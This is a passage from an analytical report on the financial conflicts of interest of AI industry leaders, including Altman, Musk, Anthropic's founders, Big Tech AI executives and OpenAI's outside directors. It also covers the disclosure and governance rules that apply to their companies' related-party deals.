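OpenAI's link with Retro is a research partnership, so any benefit to Retro would come from OpenAI's staff and models rather than from an inflated purchase price, which is the usual worry. If OpenAI's researchers help a biotech company design better proteins or choose better experiments, that help could be worth more to the company than a cash contract, and harder to value. OpenAI also gains if it learns how to make its models useful in biology and can show the results to other customers. To judge whether the partnership favours Altman, a director would want to know how OpenAI chose Retro, whether other biotech companies could get the same help, and who owns any discoveries.

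Stripe is a much simpler case because companies all over the internet use it to take card payments, and OpenAI would have had good reason to choose it even if Altman had never owned a share. If Stripe were worth $100 billion, Altman's $633 million holding would be 0.63% of the company, and his share of an extra $100 million in profit from OpenAI's business would be about $630,000. His holding is large because Stripe grew enormously after he invested, and OpenAI is one of its many customers.

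Brockman reportedly has a large stake in Stripe too, so someone other than OpenAI's two most senior executives should decide whether to renew Stripe's contract. This is easy to arrange for a standard service with published prices and several competitors.

### Tools for Humanity

Altman also co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, a system for proving that an internet user is a real person. To join, someone looks into a device called an orb, which photographs their eyes. Software turns the pattern of the iris into a code and checks whether that code is already registered. If it isn't, the person receives a World ID, which they can use to show a website that they are human and have only one account, without giving their name.

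Websites used to screen out automated accounts with puzzles that were hard for software, but modern AI can solve many of them and can write messages that pass for a person's. A company that sells proof of humanity should find more customers as these AI systems spread. OpenAI sells some of the best ones, so Altman has an interest both in a technology that causes the problem and in a product meant to solve it. This doesn't show that he wants the problem to get worse, and he could reasonably answer that somebody had to start working on it early.

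The World holding could also gain value without any improvement in AI, if a wave of AI-driven fraud frightened banks and social networks into asking users for a World ID. There would be little demand if AI spread widely but nobody minded the fake accounts. A pause in AI development would affect World less than Helion, because existing models are already good enough to impersonate people.

Altman would gain little through World from general pessimism about AI, though. World would benefit from concern about fake accounts, scams and impersonation, which gives people a reason to want proof that they are dealing with a human, but not directly from concern that AI might escape human control. Public alarm could even hurt World if people became more reluctant to let a technology company scan their eyes, or if governments introduced their own digital identity systems.

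There is no known agreement between OpenAI and Tools for Humanity. The company is not among the nine on the Oakland list, which is consistent with no agreement existing by the spring of 2026. The list isn't conclusive, since it also omits Rain.

The two companies are indirectly connected through Merge Labs. Alex Blania, the chief executive of Tools for Humanity, and Sandro Herbig, who leads its product and engineering work, are both co-founders of Merge. AI News reported that they have said they will keep their existing jobs. OpenAI's investment in Merge therefore supports a company run partly by Altman's colleagues from Tools for Humanity, although the money belongs to Merge.

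A future agreement could be worth a great deal to Altman even if OpenAI paid nothing. If ChatGPT let users sign in with a World ID, or offered extra features to people who had one, many of its users might register. Tools for Humanity would gain customers and publicity, and other websites would have more reason to accept World ID. OpenAI's staff might see this as an ordinary product design choice, so a conflict policy limited to purchases and investments might not cover it.

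## Elon Musk's companies around xAI

Elon Musk runs several large companies that trade with one another, and most of his known financial interest in AI consists of shares in them. Tesla makes electric cars and large batteries. SpaceX launches rockets and sells internet access through its Starlink satellites. xAI trains the Grok models and has belonged to SpaceX since 2 February 2026. SpaceX also gained the social network X, formerly Twitter, in that deal, because xAI had taken over X in 2025.

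SpaceX published its S-1 on 20 May 2026, before its initial public offering. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two weeks later, lists Musk's shares, his votes, and the deals among his companies.

### Shares and votes

The offering was due to leave Musk with about 40% of SpaceX's shares and 82.4% of its votes. Most of the gap comes from his Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the shares sold to the public carry one. The rest comes from 1.3 billion restricted shares, which carry about a fifth of all the votes. He can vote these shares now but will keep them only if SpaceX meets certain targets.

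A billion of the restricted shares depend on SpaceX's market value and on a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The other 302 million depend on market value and on data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. SpaceX's goal is a thousandth of that, to put 100 gigawatts a year into orbit, so the award gives Musk only a remote incentive to favour data centres in space.

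His ordinary SpaceX shares matter far more. They were worth about $643 billion at $135 each, the price SpaceX expected to charge in its offering. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trillionaire Milestone Is Step Closer With SpaceX Filing* (2026) calculated that his total fortune would reach $1.1 trillion if the offering valued SpaceX at $2 trillion. He held a smaller share of Tesla, about 20% in November 2025.

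SpaceX is also asking investors to value it largely as an AI company. It estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion from AI. Such estimates are part of a sales pitch. The AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, while Starlink's division earned $4.4 billion. But if doubts about AI cut SpaceX's share price by 10%, Musk would lose about $64 billion.

### Trade between the companies

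| Date | Transaction | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | xAI bought goods and services from Tesla | $191 million |
| 28 March 2025 | xAI took over X | 2.776 xAI shares for each X share |
| 2025 | xAI bought goods and services from Tesla | $506 million |
| 2025 | SpaceX bought goods and services from Tesla | $147 million |
| By 31 December 2025 | SpaceX held preferred shares in xAI | About 55 million shares |
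| 16 January 2026 | Tesla agreed to invest in xAI | About $2 billion |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX took over xAI | 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share |
| January to April 2026 | xAI bought goods and services from Tesla | $303 million |
| 2025 to April 2026 | xAI paid rent on equipment to a SpaceX director's firm | $2.8 billion |

Most of xAI's spending at Tesla goes on Megapacks, large batteries that help power its data centres. Tesla's figure for 2025 is $430.1 million, which is lower than SpaceX's, according to Electrek (2026). The two companies probably counted some batteries in different years. EV Magazine's *Tesla Reveals 73M in Transactions With Musk's Companies* reports that Tesla booked another $78.1 million from xAI in January and February 2026. Excluding April's Megapacks, SpaceX's figures for January to April come to only $34 million.

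Tesla's battery business did not depend on its sales to xAI. *Tesla Got $573 Million from SpaceX and xAI in 2025* (CleanTechnica, 2026) put the energy division's 2025 revenue at $12.77 billion, so xAI supplied about 3.4% of it. SpaceX's purchases of Tesla's Cybertruck look more unusual. Electrek reported that SpaceX bought 1,279 of the trucks in the last quarter of 2025, which was 18% of the model's US registrations. CleanTechnica considered it "more likely than not" that SpaceX was helping Tesla, though it acknowledged that Tesla earns plenty of money elsewhere.

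Musk's shareholdings give him a reason to favor SpaceX over Tesla. Suppose Tesla sells batteries to xAI, which SpaceX owns, for $100 million less than another customer would pay. Ignoring tax, Musk loses $20 million through his fifth of Tesla and gains $40 million through his 40% of SpaceX. He gains $20 million overall, while Tesla's other shareholders lose $80 million. If SpaceX bought Tesla trucks it did not need, Musk would lose money unless the extra sales raised Tesla's share price.

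SpaceX states that its own dealings with Tesla are on terms "no less favorable to SpaceX" than an unrelated company would offer. Terms that favored SpaceX at Tesla's expense would also meet that standard. SpaceX's description of xAI's much larger purchases from Tesla includes no similar assurance.

The largest contracts are with Valor Equity Partners, which Musk does not run. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director. Valor leases computing equipment to xAI, and three of the leases commit xAI to pay $20.2 billion over their lives. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Sriram reported that SpaceX classed some of the Valor deals as failed sale-and-leasebacks. In such a deal, a company sells equipment and rents it back but keeps most of the benefits of ownership, so its accounts treat the sale money as a loan. SpaceX had about $9 billion of debt from two such deals,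 completed in November 2025 and January 2026.

Gracias controls a 4% economic stake in SpaceX through various funds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026). That stake would give him little reason to keep xAI's rents low. If xAI overpaid Valor by $100 million, the funds' SpaceX shares would bear only about $4 million of the cost. No evidence has emerged that the rents are too high, and xAI needed a lot of equipment quickly.

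### How an exchange ratio moves value

Musk was Tesla's chief executive and controlled xAI when Tesla agreed in January 2026 to invest $2 billion in xAI. Tesla said it had invested on the same market terms as the other investors in the round, according to Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk's xAI cash furnace* (2026). *Tesla's $2 Billion xAI Bet Comes With A Big Pivot* (Chowdhry, 2026) reported that Tesla also cited a review under its board's fiduciary duties and its policy on related-party transactions. Musk told investors, "We're just doing what shareholders asked us to do, pretty much," according to Fortune (2026).

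Paying the same price as outside investors is a safeguard for Tesla, because those investors had no reason to overpay for its sake. The matching price does not show whether a carmaker should have bought the shares at all.

Seventeen days after Tesla's agreement, SpaceX took over xAI and gave 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. SpaceX later split each of its shares into five, so each xAI share converts to 0.7165 of a current SpaceX share. Tesla owned 18,990,195 SpaceX shares in May. If all of them came from the January investment, Tesla had held about 26.5 million xAI shares and paid about $75.46 for each.

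SpaceX also offered some xAI staff $75.46 a share in cash in place of SpaceX stock, so the merger seems to have valued xAI at the same price per share that Tesla had just paid. If 0.1433 of a SpaceX share was worth $75.46, a whole share was worth about $527, or $105 after the split. At the expected offer price of $135, Tesla's stake was worth almost $2.6 billion, a paper gain of about $560 million.

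Tesla did well on these numbers, but they can't show whether the exchange ratio was fair. Only the relative value of the two companies matters in a share exchange, so doubling the stated value of both would leave everyone with the same fraction of the combined business. If xAI was worth 10% less relative to SpaceX than the deal assumed, a fair ratio would have been about 0.129, and Tesla would have received 1.9 million fewer shares. At $135 each, those shares were worth about $256 million, most of which would have stayed with SpaceX's earlier shareholders.

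The sums for all of xAI's investors together were much larger. At the end of 2025, xAI had about 1.9 billion preferred shares outstanding, worth $144 billion at the merger price, as well as common shares. A 10% error in the ratio would have moved more than $10 billion from one group of shareholders to the other.

An error in the exchange ratio may have little net effect on a person who controls both companies. For example, suppose an owner holds 40% of the buyer and 50% of the target (the second figure is invented), and a ratio that favors the target moves $10 billion from the buyer's shareholders to the target's. The owner loses $4 billion as a shareholder of the buyer and gains $5 billion as a shareholder of the target. The buyer's outside shareholders lose $6 billion, and the target's gain $5 billion. Musk's large holdings in both companies were therefore a poor guarantee that either group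 of outside shareholders would get a fair deal.

SpaceX's accounts don't help much in judging whether it overpaid for xAI, either. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer records what it paid, including any premium over the value of the target's assets, and may have to write that premium down if the business disappoints. Because Musk already controlled both companies, SpaceX combined their books at the old values and recorded no premium, so it will never have to report such a write-down.

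SpaceX's earlier shareholders also took on xAI's debts. In March 2026 the merged company repaid xAI notes that carried 12.5% interest and paid a $518 million penalty for doing so early. The repayment may still save money, since the company could borrow at a much lower rate.

### Renting Colossus to Anthropic

In May 2026, Anthropic, which trains the Claude models and competes with xAI, agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX. The agreements give Anthropic the use of about 325,000 Nvidia chips across Colossus, xAI's first giant data centre, and its successor, Colossus II. SpaceX kept the hardware, although people often describe the deal as a sale of capacity at the first site.

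Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026. If the contract runs to the end, the full-price months alone will bring in about $44 billion. A year's rent at full price is $15 billion, almost five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's entire AI business. SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

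SpaceX may not receive the full headline revenue, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Willison (2026) highlighted this clause, quoting the original S-1. The June amendment added that the right to cancel begins after an initial three months. After that, SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion at any time.

SpaceX now earns money from a rival lab's growth because it rents chips to Anthropic. If customers leave Grok for Claude, SpaceX loses subscriptions, but Anthropic has more reason to keep renting SpaceX's chips. The arrangement also changes how Musk would be affected by a slowdown in AI, which he publicly supported in 2023. Before the deal, a slowdown that affected only xAI's competitors would have helped him. Now, if a slowdown led Anthropic to cancel, SpaceX would lose up to $15 billion a year in revenue unless it found another tenant or used the chips profitably itself.

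The cancellation clause also gives Musk some power over Anthropic, though using it would mean giving up the rent. SpaceX told investors that it could reallocate the capacity to its own projects if needed, and Anthropic might struggle to replace 325,000 chips in three months.

### Shareholders' objections

When Tesla announced its investment in xAI, some Tesla shareholders were already suing Musk for breach of fiduciary duty over his founding of xAI, Electrek reported. Directors and officers generally may not take business opportunities that belong to their company. Tesla was developing self-driving cars and humanoid robots, so its shareholders can argue that a new AI business should have been Tesla's. Musk can answer that making chatbots is a different business from making cars.

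Tesla executives defended the investment by saying that owning part of xAI would spare Tesla from spending similar resources on AI, according to Fortune. That is a sensible reason to invest, but it also lends some support to the plaintiffs, because it suggests that Tesla needed the kind of work xAI does. Tesla had to pay $2 billion for a small stake in a company that the plaintiffs object to Musk having founded separately. The suit was still under way in January 2026, and no judgment or settlement appears to have followed.

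CleanTechnica has also complained that Musk often takes staff or other resources from one of his companies to help another through a difficult period. Sharing can benefit both companies if the borrower pays a fair price. SpaceX, for example, charged Tesla $2 million for the use of its aircraft in 2025. A fair price is much harder to set when a company lends a good engineer for three months.

SpaceX's shareholders would find it harder to bring a case like the one at Tesla. SpaceX's charter lets Musk own competing businesses and waives the company's claim to certain opportunities that come to him or some of its directors. Its bylaws also require arbitration in some disputes. SpaceX disclosed these terms as risks before the offering, so investors could take them into account when deciding what to pay for shares.

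More conflicts are likely, because Tesla and SpaceX are planning joint projects. These include Terafab, a chip-manufacturing venture with Intel, and Macrohard, AI software meant to do office work. As of June 2026, Tesla and SpaceX had not settled the financial terms or who would own the resulting inventions. Sriram reported that Tesla was also building a solar factory to supply SpaceX's planned data centres in orbit.

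Merging Tesla and SpaceX would have removed many of these conflicts, but only after a major dispute over price. Musk called a merger "a good idea" in October 2026, and both companies formed special committees at shareholders' request (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'*). Such committees usually consist of directors with no personal interest in the deal, who negotiate in place of the person on both sides. Musk owned twice as large a share of SpaceX as of Tesla, so he stood to gain from an exchange ratio that favoured SpaceX.

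The companies ended the talks on 7 December because the committees could not agree on a valuation and other terms, according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). Musk had publicly favoured a merger, so the end of the talks is good evidence that at least one committee was willing to refuse him. Tesla's shares fell more than 8% in early trading, while SpaceX's rose about 2% before the market opened. Investors seem to have expected a deal to favour Tesla's shareholders over SpaceX's.

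### Disclosure and the location of the interest

Musk's companies have to disclose much more than OpenAI does. Tesla and SpaceX must both report their dealings with insiders, and SpaceX's list includes items as small as the roughly $100,000 in rent that X paid in 2024 to a subsidiary of The Boring Company, Musk's tunnelling business. OpenAI is still private, and the best list of Altman's holdings became public only because Musk sued the company. But SpaceX and xAI were both private when they made most of these deals, and until SpaceX published its S-1, outsiders had to rely largely on Tesla's disclosures. Since the merger, SpaceX, xAI and X have published one set of accounts, which leaves out everything they buy from or owe to one another.

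Musk's interest in the AI buildout also lies mostly inside companies he runs, whereas Altman's lies almost entirely outside OpenAI. SpaceX's investors know that Musk will profit if AI grows, and they will profit with him. Tesla's investors are in a weaker position when the two companies do business, because Musk owns twice as large a share of SpaceX as he does of Tesla. He could hardly recuse himself routinely from Tesla's dealings with SpaceX, since he is chief executive of both, so Tesla's investors depend mainly on its other directors for protection.

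## Leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, Meta and newer labs

Musk's lawsuit made public lists of Altman's and Brockman's shareholdings, some of their private emails, and days of questioning about who owned what. No court has examined the finances of most other AI leaders in the same way, so those with few known holdings may have others that nobody has looked for.

### Anthropic's founders

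Anthropic has the best public record of the companies in this group because it filed an S-1 in October 2026 and listed its shares the following month. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded it in 2021, and they own almost equal stakes. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had 240.6 million shares, or about 1.4% of the company. Benjamin Mann, another early employee, is often called a co-founder too, but the S-1 doesn't list him as one or disclose his stake.

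The Information had earlier reported that Amodei owned roughly 2%, citing a person close to Anthropic. Both figures are probably right, because Lichtenberg's 1.4% is a fraction of all the shares that could exist once employees use their options and Amazon converts its loan notes. At $85 a share, the price the day after the listing, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, which implies about 13 billion existing shares. Amodei owned about 1.8% of those.

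Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calculated in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* that this made each founder's stake worth about $20 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $2 billion. Amodei therefore has a large, fully disclosed financial interest in his own company's growth, which makes his position much more like that of Brockman, who holds $30 billion of OpenAI equity, than like Altman's.

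The seven founders also have far more votes than their shares would give them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company they control, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to any money. The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested".

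The Information reported that the trust was down to three members from its usual five after one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Even trustees who own no shares have a possible financial interest in staying on good terms with the company's managers if they can move straight into a senior post there. Cuéllar may never have thought about such a job while he was a trustee.

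### The promise to give 80% away

All seven Anthropic founders have pledged 80% of their personal equity in the company to philanthropy. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that, according to the S-1, the pledges are voluntary and not legally binding.

A founder with $20 billion in shares who kept the promise in full would have $4 billion left, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost him $400 million instead of $2 billion. Since few people could spend even $4 billion, the pledge removes most of whatever personal motive the other $16 billion provided.

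The pledge doesn't remove the motive to raise the share price. The same 10% fall costs the founder's chosen causes $1.6 billion, and someone who believes that money will save lives may care about it more than about a larger personal fortune. The pledge is good evidence against simple greed, if the founders carry it out, but much weaker evidence that they would be indifferent to a slowdown that halved Anthropic's value.

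Amodei has already given 4.6 million shares to donor-advised funds, according to the S-1. These funds are accounts at a charity whose donor gives up ownership but can recommend where the money goes. At $85 a share, the shares were worth about $390 million, or a little over 2% of the value of 80% of his stake. He kept the voting rights to them under two irrevocable agreements with the charities that hold them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. He may have made other gifts that do not appear in the ownership table.

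### What Anthropic's filing can show about outside holdings

No large outside holding of Amodei's is publicly known. Anthropic had to attach its most important contracts to the S-1, and Rijo's list of them includes office leases, a credit agreement, a chip lease and financing deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. He doesn't identify any of them as a deal with a founder-owned business.

The founders may now be more likely to make outside investments, because each sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering for about $280 million before tax. Putting that money into index funds or giving it away would raise no new conflict. But if they invest in chip or energy start-ups, they will begin to build a portfolio like the one that caused Altman so much trouble, and Anthropic's shareholders may not learn of those investments unless one of the start-ups does business with Anthropic.

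Some of Anthropic's directors hold outside positions that could create conflicts of interest. Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, last updated in May 2026, lists Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Jay Kreps, who runs the data-software company Confluent, as directors. Drug companies are obvious customers for AI models, so Narasimhan could have a stake in both sides of a contract between Anthropic and Novartis. Yasmin Razavi, another director, works at Spark Capital, a venture firm that invested in Anthropic. Her interest is less of a concern because Spark gains when Anthropic's other shareholders do.

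The biggest conflicts of interest around Anthropic involve two corporate shareholders, Amazon and Google. Their stakes are together worth about $316 billion, more than twice the seven founders' combined stakes, and both companies sell Anthropic computing power. Google also competes with Anthropic.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta are publicly traded, but the people who lead their AI work are often not among the directors and top executives whose shareholdings are published. Even if they were, those disclosures would not include their private investments.

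| Person | Known outside interest | Basis | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Also runs Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet drug-discovery company | Company announcements | Whether he owns shares in it |
| Jeff Dean, Google | Invested in Emerald AI and Periodic Labs | Funding announcements | The size of his stakes |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Co-founded Inflection AI, an earlier lab | Company announcements | Whether he kept any shares |
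| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Co-founded Scale AI, which sells training data | Company announcements; press estimates of his stake | What he owns now |
| Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, Meta | Ran a venture fund, NFDG | Funding announcements and press reports | What the fund still owns |

Hassabis's second job, running Isomorphic, would be a conflict of interest even if he owned no shares, because he can influence how much of DeepMind's research and staff time goes to Isomorphic. The company designs drugs with AI and grew out of DeepMind's work on predicting protein shapes. In 2025 it raised $600 million in its first outside funding round, led by Thrive Capital, the OpenAI investor that later led Helion's round. Since then, any help that DeepMind charges too little for has benefited those investors as well as Alphabet, which is the parent of both companies.

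Dean's investments in Emerald AI and Periodic Labs are closer to the AI buildout. Emerald AI makes software that lets data centres use less electricity when the grid is under strain, so it gains customers when power is scarce. Periodic Labs uses AI to run experiments in physics and chemistry. Dean has worked at Google since 1999 and probably has far more money in Alphabet shares than in either start-up.

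Suleyman's known interest is mostly in the past. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, largely to license its models. Inflection could use the money to repay its investors. Suleyman had an apparent conflict of interest, because his new employer was paying his old company as he changed jobs. Microsoft knew about his role at Inflection, however, since the purpose of the deal was to hire him.

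Meta made a similar but much larger deal involving Wang. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, at a valuation of about $29 billion, and Wang left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale passed the money on to its shareholders. Press estimates had put Wang's stake at around 15%, which would make his share of the payout roughly $2 billion.

Wang also stayed on Scale's board. He had gone from selling training data to running AI at Meta, a Scale customer, and he stood to gain if Meta bought more from Scale. Meta's 49% stake reduced this conflict, because nearly half of any extra profit at Scale belonged to Meta. Scale's other customers had more reason to worry, and Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with Scale after the deal, presumably because they did not want a company nearly half-owned by Meta to see what data they were training on.

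Friedman and Gross joined Meta the same summer, and Meta reportedly agreed to buy a stake in their fund. Such a purchase can reduce the managers' conflict of interest if it cashes out some of their own holdings, but it also gives their employer an interest in the same start-ups. Both men also invested in CoreWeave, the data-centre company, in 2023, and in September 2025 Meta agreed to buy up to $14.2 billion of computing power from it. CoreWeave had listed its shares that March, so they may have sold before the deal. If they had not, two of Meta's senior AI people owned part of a major supplier.

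Before Gross joined Meta, he was chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a competing lab he founded with Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy. It is not publicly known whether he kept shares in it.

### Sutskever's stake in OpenAI

Sutskever's stake in a rival is much better documented. He was OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left in May 2024. In a deposition in October 2025, Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked Sutskever what his OpenAI shares were worth, and Sutskever's lawyer told him not to answer. The *ilya sutskever deposition transcript* shows that he did confirm he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that its value had risen since he left.

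At the trial seven months later, Sutskever said his stake had been worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and was now worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). That was about 0.8% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation. The earlier figure would have been about 1% of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in late 2025, so new shares may have diluted his stake or he may have sold some of it. OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at the $852 billion valuation, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. It is not public whether he took part.

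His own sworn figures are better to use than an older one that is hard to reconcile with them. *Highlights musk v altman openai*, a copy of a report by The Verge, puts his vested shares at $4 billion when Altman was dismissed. OpenAI was then arranging a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion, so he would have owned nearly 5% of the company. Before dilution, that stake would have been worth about $40 billion by May 2026. Either he had sold most of it or the $4 billion reflects a later valuation.

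The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation* said that the stake complicated Sutskever's position as a witness. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, and a large award could have reduced the value of Sutskever's shares. Sutskever also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, which is common for former directors. Although he had a financial reason to protect OpenAI, he gave testimony that Musk's side could use, telling the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". He may have thought that criticising Altman would not damage OpenAI, but the case is a warning against predicting people's testimony from their financial interests.

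Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer and now runs Thinking Machines Lab. Harrison Dupré's *Under Oath* reports that she too gave sworn testimony by video. She probably received equity at OpenAI, as its senior staff generally did, but the size of any stake is not public. Anthropic's founders still worked at OpenAI in 2019, when it began giving staff a share of future profits, and it is also unclear whether any of them kept such an interest.

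Rijo found that Anthropic has created a class of employee shares that carry votes on a few matters but no financial rights, and that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor. This keeps rivals' staff from voting at Anthropic, but they still have a financial interest in its success through their ordinary shares.

### What part of a rival does to the motive to race

Founders who own part of a competitor may compete with it less fiercely, depending on what percentage they own of each company.

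A founder's stake in a rival can be worth more than their stake in their own lab and still barely reduce the reward for beating that rival. For example, a founder might own 20% of a new lab worth $30 billion and 1% of an older rival worth $700 billion, stakes of $6 billion and $7 billion. (These numbers are invented, but investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, and Sutskever's share of it is not public.) If the new lab releases a better model and takes customers from the rival, moving $5 billion of value from one company to the other, the founder gains $1 billion on the new lab and loses $50 million on the rival, which reduces the gain by 5%.

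A founder who owned 20% of both labs would gain $1 billion on one stake and lose $1 billion on the other, so they would have no financial reason to take the customers. This is why competition regulators worry about large cross-holdings. None of the known personal stakes in rival labs is nearly that large.

If governments slowed the whole industry and both labs lost a fifth of their value, the founder in the first example would lose $1.2 billion on the new lab and $1.4 billion on the rival. Without the rival's shares, the founder would lose less than half as much. A small percentage of a very large competitor therefore gives a founder little reason to avoid racing against that competitor, but a substantial reason not to support a general slowdown.

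Two effects work in the other direction. The founder has more reason to want the rival to be careful, because an accident there could lower the value of both companies. A founder with $7 billion elsewhere would also still be rich if the new lab failed, and so is under less personal pressure to release something early to keep investors happy. Sutskever was already rich enough that the second effect is modest, and outsiders can't tell how much either one influences him.

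Large companies can have the same mixed incentives. Microsoft trains its own models under Suleyman and received 27% of OpenAI in the 2025 restructuring. If Microsoft's models took $5 billion of value from OpenAI, Microsoft would lose about $1.35 billion through its stake, offsetting part of the gain. Google faces a similar trade-off with its stake in Anthropic. Executives paid in these companies' shares have a small indirect stake in the rival lab, even if they never chose to invest in it.

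### OpenAI's outside directors

OpenAI relies on its outside directors to review deals in which Altman or Brockman has an interest, but two of those directors have substantial interests of their own. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, co-founded and runs Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents to businesses. Sierra builds its agents on models from OpenAI and others, so it gains if OpenAI lowers its prices. OpenAI also sells businesses the tools to build agents themselves, so it may compete with Sierra.

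Adebayo Ogunlesi, who joined OpenAI's board in January 2025, runs Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm owned by BlackRock. In October 2025, the firm and its partners agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion. The firm can gain if the AI buildout raises rents and land values, even if OpenAI never becomes a tenant. Ogunlesi's personal share of any gain is not public.

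OpenAI considers a director independent if they hold no equity in the company, even if they buy from OpenAI, compete with it or invest in the data centres it needs. Ogunlesi could recuse himself from a vote on a contract with one of his firm's data centres, but he could hardly do so from every discussion of how much OpenAI should build, the subject on which it most wants his expertise.

Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who had co-founded Inflection with Suleyman, took a stricter approach and left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid conflicts with his AI investments. If Taylor and Ogunlesi had done the same, OpenAI would have lost two people who know its customers and suppliers well, but its directors would have been better placed to judge other people's conflicts.

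Taylor's position matters most because he has vouched for how OpenAI handled Altman's. He testified that Altman had recused himself from approving the Reddit deal, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. This is consistent with Altman's admission that he took part in the negotiations. There is no evidence that Sierra's business with OpenAI has made Taylor lenient, but he and Altman each have a reason not to want very strict rules for executives and directors who own companies that deal with OpenAI.

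## Disclosure, recusal and the official inquiries

OpenAI's board could largely decide how strictly to treat Altman's outside holdings. American law does not stop a chief executive from owning part of a supplier, and the rules on deals between an organization and its insiders differ for listed companies, Delaware corporations and charities. OpenAI is a private Delaware company controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, so several sets of rules apply, but none covers all its dealings.

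### The rules on insiders' deals

Item 404, the SEC's rule on related-party transactions, applies to listed companies and to any company that files an S-1. For each deal above $120,000, the company has to name the insider, explain the interest and estimate its value in dollars. An S-1 has to cover the last three full financial years and the current year so far. If OpenAI publishes one in 2027, the list of deals will start in January 2024 and should include both of its power agreements with Helion. A right to buy electricity has no obvious price until somebody uses it, but few lawyers would advise leaving out a 50-gigawatt agreement with a company in which the chief executive owns almost a third of the shares.

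OpenAI could still omit much that investors would want to know. Companies report only the deals they have made or currently propose, so OpenAI would not have to mention the $500 million Helion investment it turned down, or who suggested it. Altman's request that SoftBank invest in Helion would not appear either, because OpenAI was not a party. The rule exempts stakes below ten percent, and it also exempts insiders whose only interest is a seat on the other company's board. The board exemption might let OpenAI leave out Merge Labs if Altman really owns none of it.

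Delaware's company law determines whether a deal with an insider can stand. The state amended it in March 2025, after Tesla and several other companies had reincorporated elsewhere. Shareholders now can't win damages or undo a deal on the grounds that a director or officer had an interest in it if any one of three conditions is met: disinterested directors who knew the material facts approved the deal in good faith, disinterested shareholders approved it in a free and informed vote, or it was fair to the company and its shareholders.

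The material facts expressly include the insider's part in starting, negotiating and approving the deal. Delaware therefore doesn't require a chief executive with an interest in a deal to stay out of the talks. Altman could propose a deal with Helion, argue for it and negotiate the price, and the agreement would be safe from challenge if informed, disinterested directors then approved it.

The amendments also limited the records that a suspicious shareholder can demand. Shareholders can generally see formal documents such as minutes, board papers and the questionnaires in which directors and officers report their outside interests. They normally can't demand staff messages, so a shareholder would probably never see what OpenAI's employees wrote about Helion in theirs.

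Tax law also bars a charity's board members from taking a share of its earnings, as The Fletcher School notes, but lets them do business with it at a fair price. An insider who receives more than fair value owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and 200% if they don't repay it in time. Suppose OpenAI had put $500 million into Helion and the tax authorities had accepted the June 2026 share price as fair. The shares would have been worth about $220 million, so the excess would have been about $280 million and the initial tax about $70 million.

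It is doubtful that the tax would have applied, though. A company counts as an insider only if the charity's insiders together hold more than 35% of its votes. Altman has a little over 30% of Helion's shares and Brockman has an unknown number, so Helion may be close to that threshold. The money would also have come from OpenAI's business, not directly from the charity. Payments by a subsidiary count if the charity controls it, which normally means owning more than half of it by votes or value. The OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI but appoints its directors, and lawyers could dispute which of those facts matters.

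California's statute on charities is stricter about procedure. Before a charity's directors approve a deal with one of themselves, they must investigate alternatives and conclude that the charity could not reasonably get a better deal. For Helion, that would have meant comparing it with other power suppliers. The statute doesn't directly bind OpenAI's charity, which is a Delaware corporation, but California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state and can investigate their misuse.

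| Dealing | SEC rule, in a 2027 S-1 | Delaware company law | Tax on excess benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
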